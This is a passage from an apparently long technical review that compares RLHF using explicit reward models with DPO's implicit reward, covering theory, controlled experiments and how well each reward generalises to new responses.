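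If the reward model and the policy are limited in the same way, RLHF and DPO perform equally well. If their limits differ, Shi and colleagues show that either method can do better, even when one model can represent everything the other can and more. In one of their examples, the only available reward model ranks one of the two good responses below the bad one. RLHF still beats DPO, by 0.73 to 0.67, because the mistaken score makes the policy concentrate on the other good response. In another, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse than DPO, but by only about five millionths. These examples prove that a difference can exist, but not how large it will be in practice.

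Shi and colleagues also study online DPO. A reward model often labels the new pairs in online DPO, but in their theory the labels follow true human preferences, as if people judged every new pair during training. Even with such labels, online DPO cannot always overcome a weak policy. In the spelling example, the probability of each response stays at one third, just as it does with ordinary DPO.

Online DPO can help when the policy and the reward model have the same limits. If the rewards are changed to 24 for American spelling, 12 for British and 0 for mixed, and both models are still weak, RLHF and DPO both reach a value of about 15.6, while online DPO reaches 20.3. As the policy shifts towards American spelling, it rarely produces the pairs of British and mixed spelling that were holding it back. A developer who can afford to keep asking people for comparisons might therefore do better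 than RLHF without training a reward model, although this is much more expensive than plain DPO.

Shi and colleagues ran experiments on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), treating an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was weakened, and worse when only the reward model was weakened or when both were. They attribute the last result to an especially weak reward model. The results support the theory's predictions on a small scale, but because the DPO runs were online, they are poor evidence about DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs.

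It isn't obvious which weakness is more common. A reward model can be much smaller than the policy, as InstructGPT's was. But a policy has a harder job than a reward model of the same size, and looking at single tokens shows why.

### Doubts about DPO's own derivation

Some critics argue that DPO fails to match RLHF even in theory. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, claim that the two pursue the same objective only if, for every pair,

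$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

In words, the reference policy must not favour the losing response so strongly that the optimal RLHF policy favours it too. Suppose the reference policy gives the losing response A a probability of 0.90 and the winning response C a probability of 0.01, while C's reward is 2 higher and $\beta = 1$. The optimal policy raises the probability of C relative to A by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, but still produces A about 12 times as often as C.

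This problem is real, but it comes from the objective that RLHF and DPO share. With labels that match these rewards, the DPO loss is lowest at the same ratio of 12 to 1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whatever the reference policy prefers. They argue that the methods differ because the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely, so DPO has no finite stopping point. That is true if every label on the pair favours the same response, but it then applies to a good reference policy too. An explicit reward model trained on the same one-sided labels would also keep widening the gap between its scores. Their condition therefore doesn't distinguish cases where the methods agree from cases where they differ.

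They report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. This figure is based on the probabilities of whole responses, and longer responses are less probable because they contain more tokens. An extra 200 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8 each lower a response's log-probability by about 45. The standard deviation of the log-probability differences in their data is 46.7, so length alone could account for many of the violations.

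Yang and colleagues' remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), changes the DPO loss to require a larger gap between the preferred and rejected responses, and the required gap grows when the reference policy assigns both a low probability. To test it, they deliberately spoiled the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% of the dataset, then trained on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model judges the answers, DPO won 17.2% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, and CPO won 27.6%. With an ordinary reference policy and a different judge, DPO won 25.1% and CPO won 26.6%. A bad reference policy can therefore hurt DPO badly, and a developer can repair much of the damage without a reward model. The experiments didn't include RLHF, so they can't show whether using a reward model would have worked better.

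Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, object to DPO's implicit reward. They prove that DPO-type losses have flaws in how they keep the policy near the reference policy and in how they balance the reference policy against the preference data. They trace both flaws to the step that rewrites the reward in terms of the policy. Their alternative, EXPO, skips that step and adds loss terms they chose directly for the behaviour they wanted. Like DPO, it has no separate reward model. If they are right, the flaws are specific to DPO's formula and don't undermine the broader case for training on preferences directly.

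### A score for every token

Unlike a standard explicit reward model, the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so it also shows how much each token contributed to a response's score, even though annotators judged only whole responses.

The token scores have a precise meaning. Swamy and colleagues credit it to *From r to Q\**, a 2024 follow-up to the DPO paper by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, and Shi and colleagues restate the derivation. For an unfinished response, let

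$$q^*(x, y_{\le k}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right) \,\middle|\, y_{\le k}\right],$$

where the average runs over all the ways the reference policy might finish it. This is a value function: it estimates how well the response is likely to turn out, with extra weight on the best outcomes. For the optimal policy, the implicit reward of token $k$ is the change in that estimate when the token arrives:

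$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})} = q^*(x, y_{\le k}) - q^*(x, y_{<k}).$$

A token that improves the prospects of the response gets a positive score, and one that damages them gets a negative score.

For example, a maths problem might have two steps, each treated as one token. The reference policy first picks a sound method half the time and a faulty one otherwise. It then reaches the right answer 80% of the time with the sound method and 10% with the faulty one. The reward is 2 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 1$.

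| Method | Answer | Reward | Score for the method | Score for the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | 2 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0 | 0.46 | −1.81 | −1.35 |
| Faulty | Right | 2 | −0.86 | 1.51 | 0.65 |
| Faulty | Wrong | 0 | −0.86 | −0.49 | −1.35 |

The totals, like the rewards, depend only on the final answer. The separate scores also show where each solution went right or wrong. The solution in the second row began well, then lost 1.81 at the last step. A training procedure could use this to discourage the mistake without discouraging the sound method before it.

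*Process rewards* are scores for the individual steps of a solution. Collecting them from people is laborious because someone has to check each step. Shi and colleagues accept that learning a value function can provide this finer information, and cite two works that pursue the idea: *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, by Yuan, Li and colleagues, and *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, by Cui, Yuan and colleagues. An implicit reward used this way provides scores for other training runs, so it complements reinforcement learning as much as it competes with it.

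The scores depend on how well the reference policy can follow up each step, as well as on the quality of the step itself. If the reference policy finished the sound method correctly only 10% of the time, the sound and faulty methods would both score zero. The formula also describes the optimal policy, which a policy trained on a limited number of comparisons only approximates.

The same feature makes DPO's task harder. In the maths example, an explicit reward model only has to recognise a right answer, so two reward values are enough. A DPO policy has to learn six different token scores, which depend on how often the reference policy succeeds after each method. Swamy and colleagues point out that converting between a policy and its value function is easy, but deriving either one from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. DPO avoids running reinforcement learning, but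 its policy still has to learn the solution to that problem.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be too weak for its task, so the case that favours RLHF would be the more common one. They also argue that the harder target requires more comparisons, and prove this for a simplified two-token task.

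## Comparisons of the two routes on the same preference data

When a reward model learns from the same preference pairs as a DPO policy, the two routes should in theory perform equally well under idealised conditions. In most experiments, the reward model route has done better, by margins from less than one point on an average of benchmarks to more than ten points in win rate. The margin depends heavily on what the experimenters measured and on what else differed between the training runs. PPO, for instance, has a reward model, but it also uses a different algorithm from DPO and trains on fresh responses.

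### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why DPO often led academic benchmarks even though ChatGPT and Claude were trained with reward models. They suspected that researchers were running PPO badly, so they looked for better settings and then compared the two methods on dialogue and programming.

For dialogue, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, a dataset of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant responses. A separate reward model, not used in training, gave the supervised fine-tuned model an average score of 0.532, the DPO model 0.611 and the PPO model 0.718. In a direct comparison, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's response in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, and called the rest ties.

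The algorithm explains only part of this gap. When the DPO model was trained on fresh responses of its own, with a reward model choosing the winners, its score rose to 0.678, about three-fifths of the way to PPO's.

Tuning PPO mattered much less for dialogue than for programming. Xu and colleagues improved PPO with much larger batches, a reference policy that slowly follows the tuned policy, and advantage normalisation, which rescales the gaps between actual and expected rewards to keep updates a consistent size. On the HH-RLHF dialogue data, these changes raised PPO's score only from 0.706 to 0.718, and even the basic version beat DPO. On the introductory problems of APPS, a programming benchmark, the starting 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% within five attempts. Basic PPO reduced that to 18.0%, while the improved version raised it to 44.4%.

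The programming experiments are weaker evidence about reward models, because PPO didn't use a learned one. It received 10 points for a program that passed every test and 0 for any other. On CodeContest, a harder benchmark, PPO raised the share of solved problems from 15.2% to 22.4%, while DPO produced meaningless code and solved none. This shows that a DPO run can fail badly, but doesn't measure how much a reward model would have learned from DPO's pairs.

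Xu and colleagues also used SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 response pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B. Helpfulness is on a scale where the dataset creators' model scores zero.

| Training run | Helpfulness | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO from the original starting model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
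| PPO from the original starting model | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| DPO after fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| PPO after the same fine-tuning | 4.47 | 99.6% |
| DPO after also removing pairs with two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO after removing pairs with two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |

DPO did much better once the starting model had learned to write responses like those in the dataset. This supports the original DPO paper's advice to fine-tune on the preferred responses before running DPO when those responses come from another model.

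Xu and colleagues use the scores in the last row as DPO's result in their main comparison, where PPO looks far more helpful at a similar level of safety. But that DPO run left out the pairs with two safe responses, which were the ones labeled for helpfulness, so it had little chance to learn helpfulness. The unfiltered runs make a fairer comparison, and in them PPO scores better on both helpfulness and safety from either starting model.

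*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is stricter about keeping the labelled data equal. Its experiments started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model built on Llama 2, and used five preference datasets of at most 60,908 pairs each. For each dataset, the researchers trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO. The PPO runs used the same prompts and a reward model trained on the same pairs. The researchers averaged scores from 11 benchmarks. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's in three of the benchmark categories.

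| Preference data | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 |

PPO has a higher average than DPO on all five datasets. Its mean lead of 0.7 points is statistically significant at the 5% level, but much smaller than the 6.3 points DPO gained from switching from Chatbot Arena to UltraFeedback.

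PPO scored higher than DPO on coding on all five datasets, but lower on truthfulness on four of them. Its average safety gain of 2.3 points came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena. It was slightly ahead on safety on StackExchange and slightly behind on the other three datasets. PPO also gained 1.3 points on reasoning tasks, possibly because PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems.

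A further pair of runs used Llama 3 8B. DPO averaged 64.1 and PPO, with a reward model of the same size, averaged 64.9. (A sentence in the paper describes DPO as the better method here, but its reported scores show the opposite.)

Both studies used HH-RLHF. GPT-4 clearly preferred PPO in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, while the two methods were 0.1 points apart on the 11 benchmarks in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. The studies also differed in their base models and in how many pairs they used, so the evaluation may not be the only cause. But *Unpacking DPO and PPO* itself found a larger gap on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges open-ended responses and PPO's average lead was 3.4 points. A reward model may therefore improve the qualities that affect such judgments more than it improves correctness.

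### Fresh responses against a fixed dataset

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied the role of fresh responses. According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, they used IPO, a close relative of DPO, to compare training on a fixed dataset with several ways of updating or reordering the data during training. Online training had a clear advantage. They tested possible causes and found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explained the gap by itself.

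They also noticed that policies trained offline became better at choosing the winner of a pair but worse at writing responses, while policies trained online showed the reverse. A policy can improve at one and get worse at the other because the implicit reward measures only how a response's probability has changed from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a good answer and a bad answer a probability of 5% each. A tuned policy that gives the good one 2% and the bad one 1% still ranks them correctly, but it writes something else 97% of the time. A developer who chose between policies by their accuracy on held-out pairs could easily pick the one that writes worse responses.

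Tang and colleagues concluded that *on-policy* sampling, drawing responses from the policy being trained, is pivotal. Swamy and colleagues found this explanation incomplete. Labelling those responses with a reward model trained on the same preference pairs adds no new human judgements, so the benefit of sampling them still has to be explained.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) offer a partial answer. They tried to reconcile studies that found online reinforcement learning important with others that found offline or even purely supervised training sufficient. Using simplified problems and full-scale language models, they studied on-policy sampling together with *negative gradients*, which are updates that lower the probability of bad responses. DPO has negative gradients but lacks on-policy sampling, while supervised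 fine-tuning on the preferred responses has neither.

Tajwar and colleagues argue that both techniques make training *mode-seeking*, meaning the policy concentrates on a few high-scoring responses instead of spreading its probability over everything that resembles the data. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that they found this matters when the best responses are far from what the starting model usually writes and the preference data are skewed. Earlier studies could therefore have reached different conclusions simply because they used different tasks. If the starting model already writes good responses fairly often, a fixed dataset is more likely to contain the comparisons the policy needs.

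### A controlled experiment on summaries

Swamy and colleagues removed the difference in algorithms by using DPO for both routes. The task was to summarise forum posts in at most 53 tokens, and the models were open Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The procedure had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on about 117,000 example summaries. This gave them the starting policy.
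2. From that starting policy they trained an ordinary DPO policy with one pass through about 92,900 human preference pairs. Separately, they trained a reward model from the same starting policy on the same pairs.
3. For each prompt in the preference data, the starting policy wrote 25 new summaries. The reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new preference pair.
4. They trained the starting policy on these new pairs with DPO, using the same learning rate, batch size, $\beta$ and number of updates as in the ordinary DPO run.

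Swamy and colleagues call this second route online DPO, although they generated all the summaries in a single batch before training. The reward model therefore never scored summaries that the policy generated later in the run. They used the reward model only to choose pairs, and they did not use PPO.

Swamy and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged the policies on 600 test posts. The win rate of the policy trained on the reward model's pairs was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the ordinary DPO policy's. The gap stayed roughly the same when both routes used smaller fractions of the human data.

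The next experiment tested whether the reward model could improve a policy that had already learned from the human pairs. The DPO policy generated 25 summaries for each prompt, the same reward model ranked them, and the policy trained for another round on the best and worst. It improved again without new human labels. An equally long second pass over the original human pairs didn't improve it as much.

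The equivalence theorem rules out this improvement because it assumes that direct training has already found the best policy the pairs support. Here the two routes shared a network, a starting point and a dataset, so the difference must come from how training uses the comparisons. Swamy and colleagues think the reward model learned more from them because judging a summary is easier than writing one. When they limited summaries to two words, the extra round added only about 1 percentage point.

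### Tuning, training steps and judges

Poor tuning of DPO probably doesn't explain the gap. Swamy and colleagues spent a lot of time choosing DPO's settings, and their offline DPO runs scored significantly higher than those in earlier work. A low learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-7}$ helped considerably, and they reused it for the online runs. Nvidia's less successful DPO experiment used a rate 30 times as high. Xu and colleagues, by comparison, put much of their effort into improving PPO, although those improvements had little effect on their HH-RLHF results.

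Both routes used the same human data and the same number of policy updates. At a batch size of 128, each pass through the human pairs takes about 730 updates. However, the online route uses considerably more computation because it must also train the reward model and generate up to 2.3 million summaries.

GPT-4o supplied every win rate, so the online policies might have benefited from one of its biases. To check this, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies with a measure that doesn't use GPT-4o:

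$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{data}\,\|\,\pi) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is small when the policy makes the recorded data likely, and the second is small when the policy stays close to the reference policy. A lower total is better, and the online policies did better on this measure too, so a quirk of GPT-4o is less likely to be the whole explanation. The measure can't replace human readers, though, because a policy can fit the recorded preferences well and still write summaries that people dislike.

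Differences in how the methods keep the policy near the reference policy can't explain the result either, because Swamy and colleagues used DPO's regularisation for both routes. They also cite work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap between DPO and online methods.

The pairs differed in more than their labels. The reward model picked the best and worst of 25 summaries, whereas the human dataset contained ordinary pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 25 are on average 3.9 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.1 for two random summaries, so online DPO trained on much clearer contrasts. People could also pick the best and worst of 25, but it would cost far more. Ranking many responses cheaply is therefore an advantage of having a reward model.

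The source of the summaries also mattered. Those in the human dataset came from a variety of other models. Swamy and colleagues then replaced this dataset with pairs that the starting policy wrote and GPT-4o labelled, and trained an ordinary DPO policy and a reward model on them as before. This time, online DPO from the starting policy only roughly matched ordinary DPO. The reward model gave no advantage when it scored the same kind of summaries it had been trained on.

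Part of the original 10-to-12-point gap therefore probably came from a mismatch between the human dataset and the model being trained. A developer who can collect labels on the starting policy's own responses might do about as well with plain DPO in the first round. But even in this experiment, a further round with the reward model improved the DPO policy. By then the policy was writing different summaries from the ones GPT-4o had labelled, and the reward model could rank them without new labels.

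### Newer results and a reversal

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), however, reports a comparison in which PPO was outperformed by both DPO and Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), a method designed to reduce over-optimisation in DPO. The paper attributes PPO's weaker result to over-optimisation of the reward model, meaning that the policy earned higher scores without becoming better. DPO and RPO avoid this failure because they don't use a reward model during training, but they can still overfit the preference pairs.

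That comparison is compatible with the result from Swamy and colleagues. Their reward model ranked samples from a fixed policy once per round, which limited how much the policy could exploit the reward model's errors. PPO keeps adjusting the policy towards whatever scores highest, so a flawed reward model can do more damage.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024; updated to cover work up to September 2025) still describes offline DPO as empirically inferior to online methods. But much of the evidence comes from small open models. The controlled experiment by Swamy and colleagues used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the broadest benchmark comparison used models of 8 and 13 billion. These results show that a reward model can help on equal preference data, but the size of the gains is a poor guide to how much one would help a current frontier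 model. A frontier model begins preference tuning with much stronger abilities, which could change how well it generalises from a fixed dataset and how accurately a reward model can judge its outputs.

### Prompts without labels

If much of a reward model's value comes from training the policy on unlabelled prompts, comparisons that use only labelled prompts understate how well the reward-model route can perform.

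In *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Li, Xu and Yu (2023) separated the benefit of new prompts from that of fresh responses. They compared DPO with two ways of using a learned reward model. One trained the policy on its own responses to the prompts in the preference data, and the other added new prompts without labels. They tested these methods on synthetic *contextual bandits*, in which a learner sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward, with no later steps. Li and colleagues concluded that training on data beyond the preference dataset was key to using the reward model's ability to generalise.

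Swamy and colleagues tested the effect of extra prompts on language models. They took the prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data, generated summaries for them with the policy, and used the reward model to choose the pairs. By their estimate, this nearly tripled the training set, but the win rate barely changed.

The disagreement may come from how much the policy can generalise by itself. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with a short and a long answer, and people always give the short answer a reward 2 points higher. The reference policy chooses each answer half the time, and $\beta = 1$. Annotators label only 100 prompts, but these are enough for a reward model to learn that shorter is better.

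If the policy has a separate setting for every prompt, training on the labelled prompts raises the probability of the short answer to 88% on those prompts and leaves it at 50% on the other 900, for an average of about 54%. Adding the unlabelled prompts raises the probability to 88% on every prompt. If the policy instead has one length setting for all prompts, the probability reaches 88% on every prompt without the unlabelled ones.

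Language models share their weights across prompts, so they resemble the second policy more than the first. The extra prompts in the summarisation experiment were also forum posts much like the labelled ones, and the policy had already learned from example summaries of them, so it had little left to gain from seeing them again. Li and colleagues used linear and neural bandits, much simpler than a language model, and their policies may have had more to gain from new situations.

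Extra prompts should therefore help most on tasks that differ from the labelled data, but the reward model's scores may be unreliable on those tasks. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* tested this by adding 20,000 maths prompts and 20,000 programming prompts to the UltraFeedback prompts, then reducing the mixture to 60,908 prompts, the size of the original set. With the 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 53.0% to 54.5%, while the average over all benchmarks fell from 62.2 to 61.9. Using the whole mixture brought no further improvement.

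With the same reward model, training on 20,000 maths prompts worked less well than training on 20,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, possibly because the reward model judged unfamiliar maths answers poorly. Targeted prompts did help with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Using GSM8K's own training questions, PPO raised accuracy from the starting model's 46% to 62%.

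## Which reward judges new responses better

Scoring new responses only helps if the scores are accurate. Researchers usually compare explicit and implicit rewards by accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%.

This accuracy matters for DPO even if the developer never uses the policy as a judge. If the implicit reward ranks a worse response above a better one, tuning has favoured the worse one.

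### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on every combination of three open models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and three preference datasets (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback), using three random seeds. They tested both rewards on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table averages each reward's accuracy over the three training datasets.

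| Starting model | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

The explicit and implicit rewards performed about equally on the familiar dataset, where the explicit reward model was ahead in 52% of runs. On the other datasets, it was ahead in more than 90% of runs. Lin and colleagues report that under distribution shift (a difference between the training and test data), the implicit reward fell short by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

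Changing the dataset reduced performance more than switching between explicit and implicit rewards did. Explicit reward models lost about 10 percentage points on average and implicit rewards lost about 13, so explicit reward models also become much less reliable on unfamiliar data.

The other datasets differed from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues tested each change separately with Gemma 2B. To change the prompts, they trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests. The second test is closer to how a reward model is used during reinforcement learning.

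The explicit reward was not always more accurate. After training on Chatbot Arena, Gemma 2B's implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit one on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset, but after training on HH-RLHF, it was about 5 points less accurate on Nectar.

### Three ways to score a summary

Swamy and colleagues separately tested two features of DPO's reward, the sum over tokens and the comparison with the reference policy. They trained an ordinary reward model, a DPO reward, and a third reward that sums token log-probabilities without a reference policy. They started all three from the same Pythia model and trained them on the same human comparisons of summaries.

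The ordinary reward model predicted held-out comparisons best, followed by the sum of token scores without a reference policy, and then DPO's reward. Scoring token by token therefore made the reward less accurate, and including the reference policy reduced its accuracy further.

The held-out summaries came from the same mixture of models as the training data. To test the rewards on newer text, Swamy and colleagues used best-of-n selection on summaries from either the supervised fine-tuned policy or the DPO policy. As they increased n, the win rates of the selected summaries settled into the same order. This test is demanding because a reward that overrates even a few bad summaries becomes more likely to pick one as n grows.

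A DPO policy could still improve its output by filtering its own summaries with its implicit reward, but the separate reward model ranked them significantly better. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement.

### What one training step does to an unseen response

Swamy and colleagues think the token-by-token reward does worse because it must learn something more complicated. Razin and colleagues propose another cause. They calculate how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of a response outside the training data. To simplify the mathematics, they assume that training changes only the network's last layer, so its hidden states stay fixed.

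Let $(x, y_w, y_l)$ be the training pair and $\bar y$ a new response to a prompt $\bar x$. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight that is larger when the model ranks the training pair incorrectly. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. The new response's words affect the change in its reward only through its hidden state, and the reward rises if that state aligns more closely with the winner's than with the loser's. Hidden states in a pretrained language model reflect meaning, so training on a comparison that "yes" won can also raise the reward for "certainly".

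The implicit reward changes by approximately

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2 \sum_{k}\Big[\sum_{j}\rho_{k,j}(y_w)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{w,<j}}\big\rangle - \sum_{j}\rho_{k,j}(y_l)\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}}, h_{x,y_{l,<j}}\big\rangle\Big].$$

This formula compares every position $k$ in the new response with every position $j$ in the two training responses. The hidden states still matter, but a coefficient that depends on the tokens now multiplies each inner product. For a training response $v$, it is

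$$\rho_{k,j}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = v_j] - \pi(\bar y_k \mid x, v_{<j}) - \pi(v_j \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_{t}\pi(t\mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi(t\mid x,v_{<j}).$$

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two terms are negative, and they are large in magnitude when each token would have been likely in the other's place. The last term measures how similar the model's predictions are at the two positions.

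Suppose the winner contains the word "good". At that position and at one position in the new response, the model gives "good" a probability of 0.5 and "great" 0.4, and spreads the remaining 0.1 thinly over other words. If the new response has "good" at its position, the coefficient is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.41 = 0.41$. If it has "great", the coefficient is $0 - 0.4 - 0.5 + 0.41 = -0.49$. An unrelated word with almost no probability gets about −0.09. When the hidden states are similar, this part of the update lowers the reward of a close synonym more than that of an irrelevant word.

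The rejected answer's part has the opposite sign and can offset some of this effect. But a paraphrase of the preferred answer can still lose reward, and a paraphrase of the rejected answer can gain it.

### When the new tokens are all unseen

Razin and colleagues turn this analysis into a theorem for a simplified case. They keep the hidden states fixed and also assume that:

- every response in the training data is a single token;
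- both kinds of reward are able to rank all the training pairs correctly;
- the learning rate is small enough for training to converge.

Both rewards then learn to rank the training pairs perfectly. On pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward stays exactly 50% accurate, however long training lasts.

Suppose a prompt asks for agreement. In training, "yes" is preferred to "no", and "sure" and "nope" never appear. Each hidden state in the table has only two entries, the first of which represents agreement. The last two columns show how one training step changes each reward. They use different units, so values can be compared only within a column.

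| Response | Hidden state | Probability | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (winner) | (1, 0) | 0.5 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| no (loser) | (−1, 0) | 0.3 | −2.0 | −1.2 |
| sure | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | +1.6 | −0.2 |
| nope | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.1 | −1.6 | −0.2 |

The explicit reward generalizes to "sure" and "nope". The implicit rewards for the two words change by the same amount, since they change only because probabilities must add up to 1. Both started at zero, so they remain tied, and Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct.

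The theorem guarantees only that, after enough training, the explicit reward model will correctly rank any pair that a particular dividing line through the hidden states ranks correctly. This line separates the training winners from the losers by the widest margin. The guarantee is therefore of no use if the hidden states don't distinguish agreement from disagreement.

The theorem also doesn't rule out implicit rewards generalising in some cases. Razin and colleagues cite Im and Li (2025), who proved under similar conditions that an implicit reward can generalise well to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same. That condition holds for a classifier that only answers "yes" or "no", but not for a chatbot, which has to choose among responses it has never seen.

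### Paraphrases of four answers

Razin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to see whether the same thing happens when training changes the whole network. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. There were only four preferred answers, which expressed agreement (such as "A truthful reply is yes"), and four rejected ones, which expressed disagreement (such as "My judgement: never").

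Both rewards ranked the original answers perfectly, including on new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward models still had an accuracy of 100%, while the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward must have learned something that favored the wrong answers. The wording may have contributed, because both paraphrases of the preferred answer begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected answers in the training data but none of the preferred ones. This fits the claim that implicit rewards rely on superficial cues, but it also made the test particularly difficult for them. Accuracy might have been closer to 50% if the paraphrases had opened differently.

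### Translations, maths and code

Razin and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of rewards on 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test responses and translated them into French and Spanish. The other tests came from RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for evaluating reward models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

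| Test pairs | Chat-trained, explicit | Chat-trained, implicit | Maths-trained, explicit | Maths-trained, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
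| RewardBench, maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

After chat training, the explicit reward models did better than the implicit rewards on every version of UltraFeedback, including in all 18 runs on the paraphrases. After maths training, both kinds were about 97% accurate on new RewardMATH pairs. The gap was larger than in chat on RewardBench's maths problems, where the explicit reward models were 98.8% accurate and the implicit rewards were barely better than guessing.

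Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to changes in wording. The paraphrase results from chat training support this less directly than they appear to. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by 6 to 7 points, so the gap of nearly 11 points already existed on the original responses. Translation lowered the accuracy of the explicit reward models by 9 to 11 points and that of the implicit rewards by only about 3. Razin and colleagues attribute the original gap to wording as well, since a held-out response can resemble a training response in meaning but use different words. That explanation is plausible, but these results don't isolate the effect of wording on the original gap.

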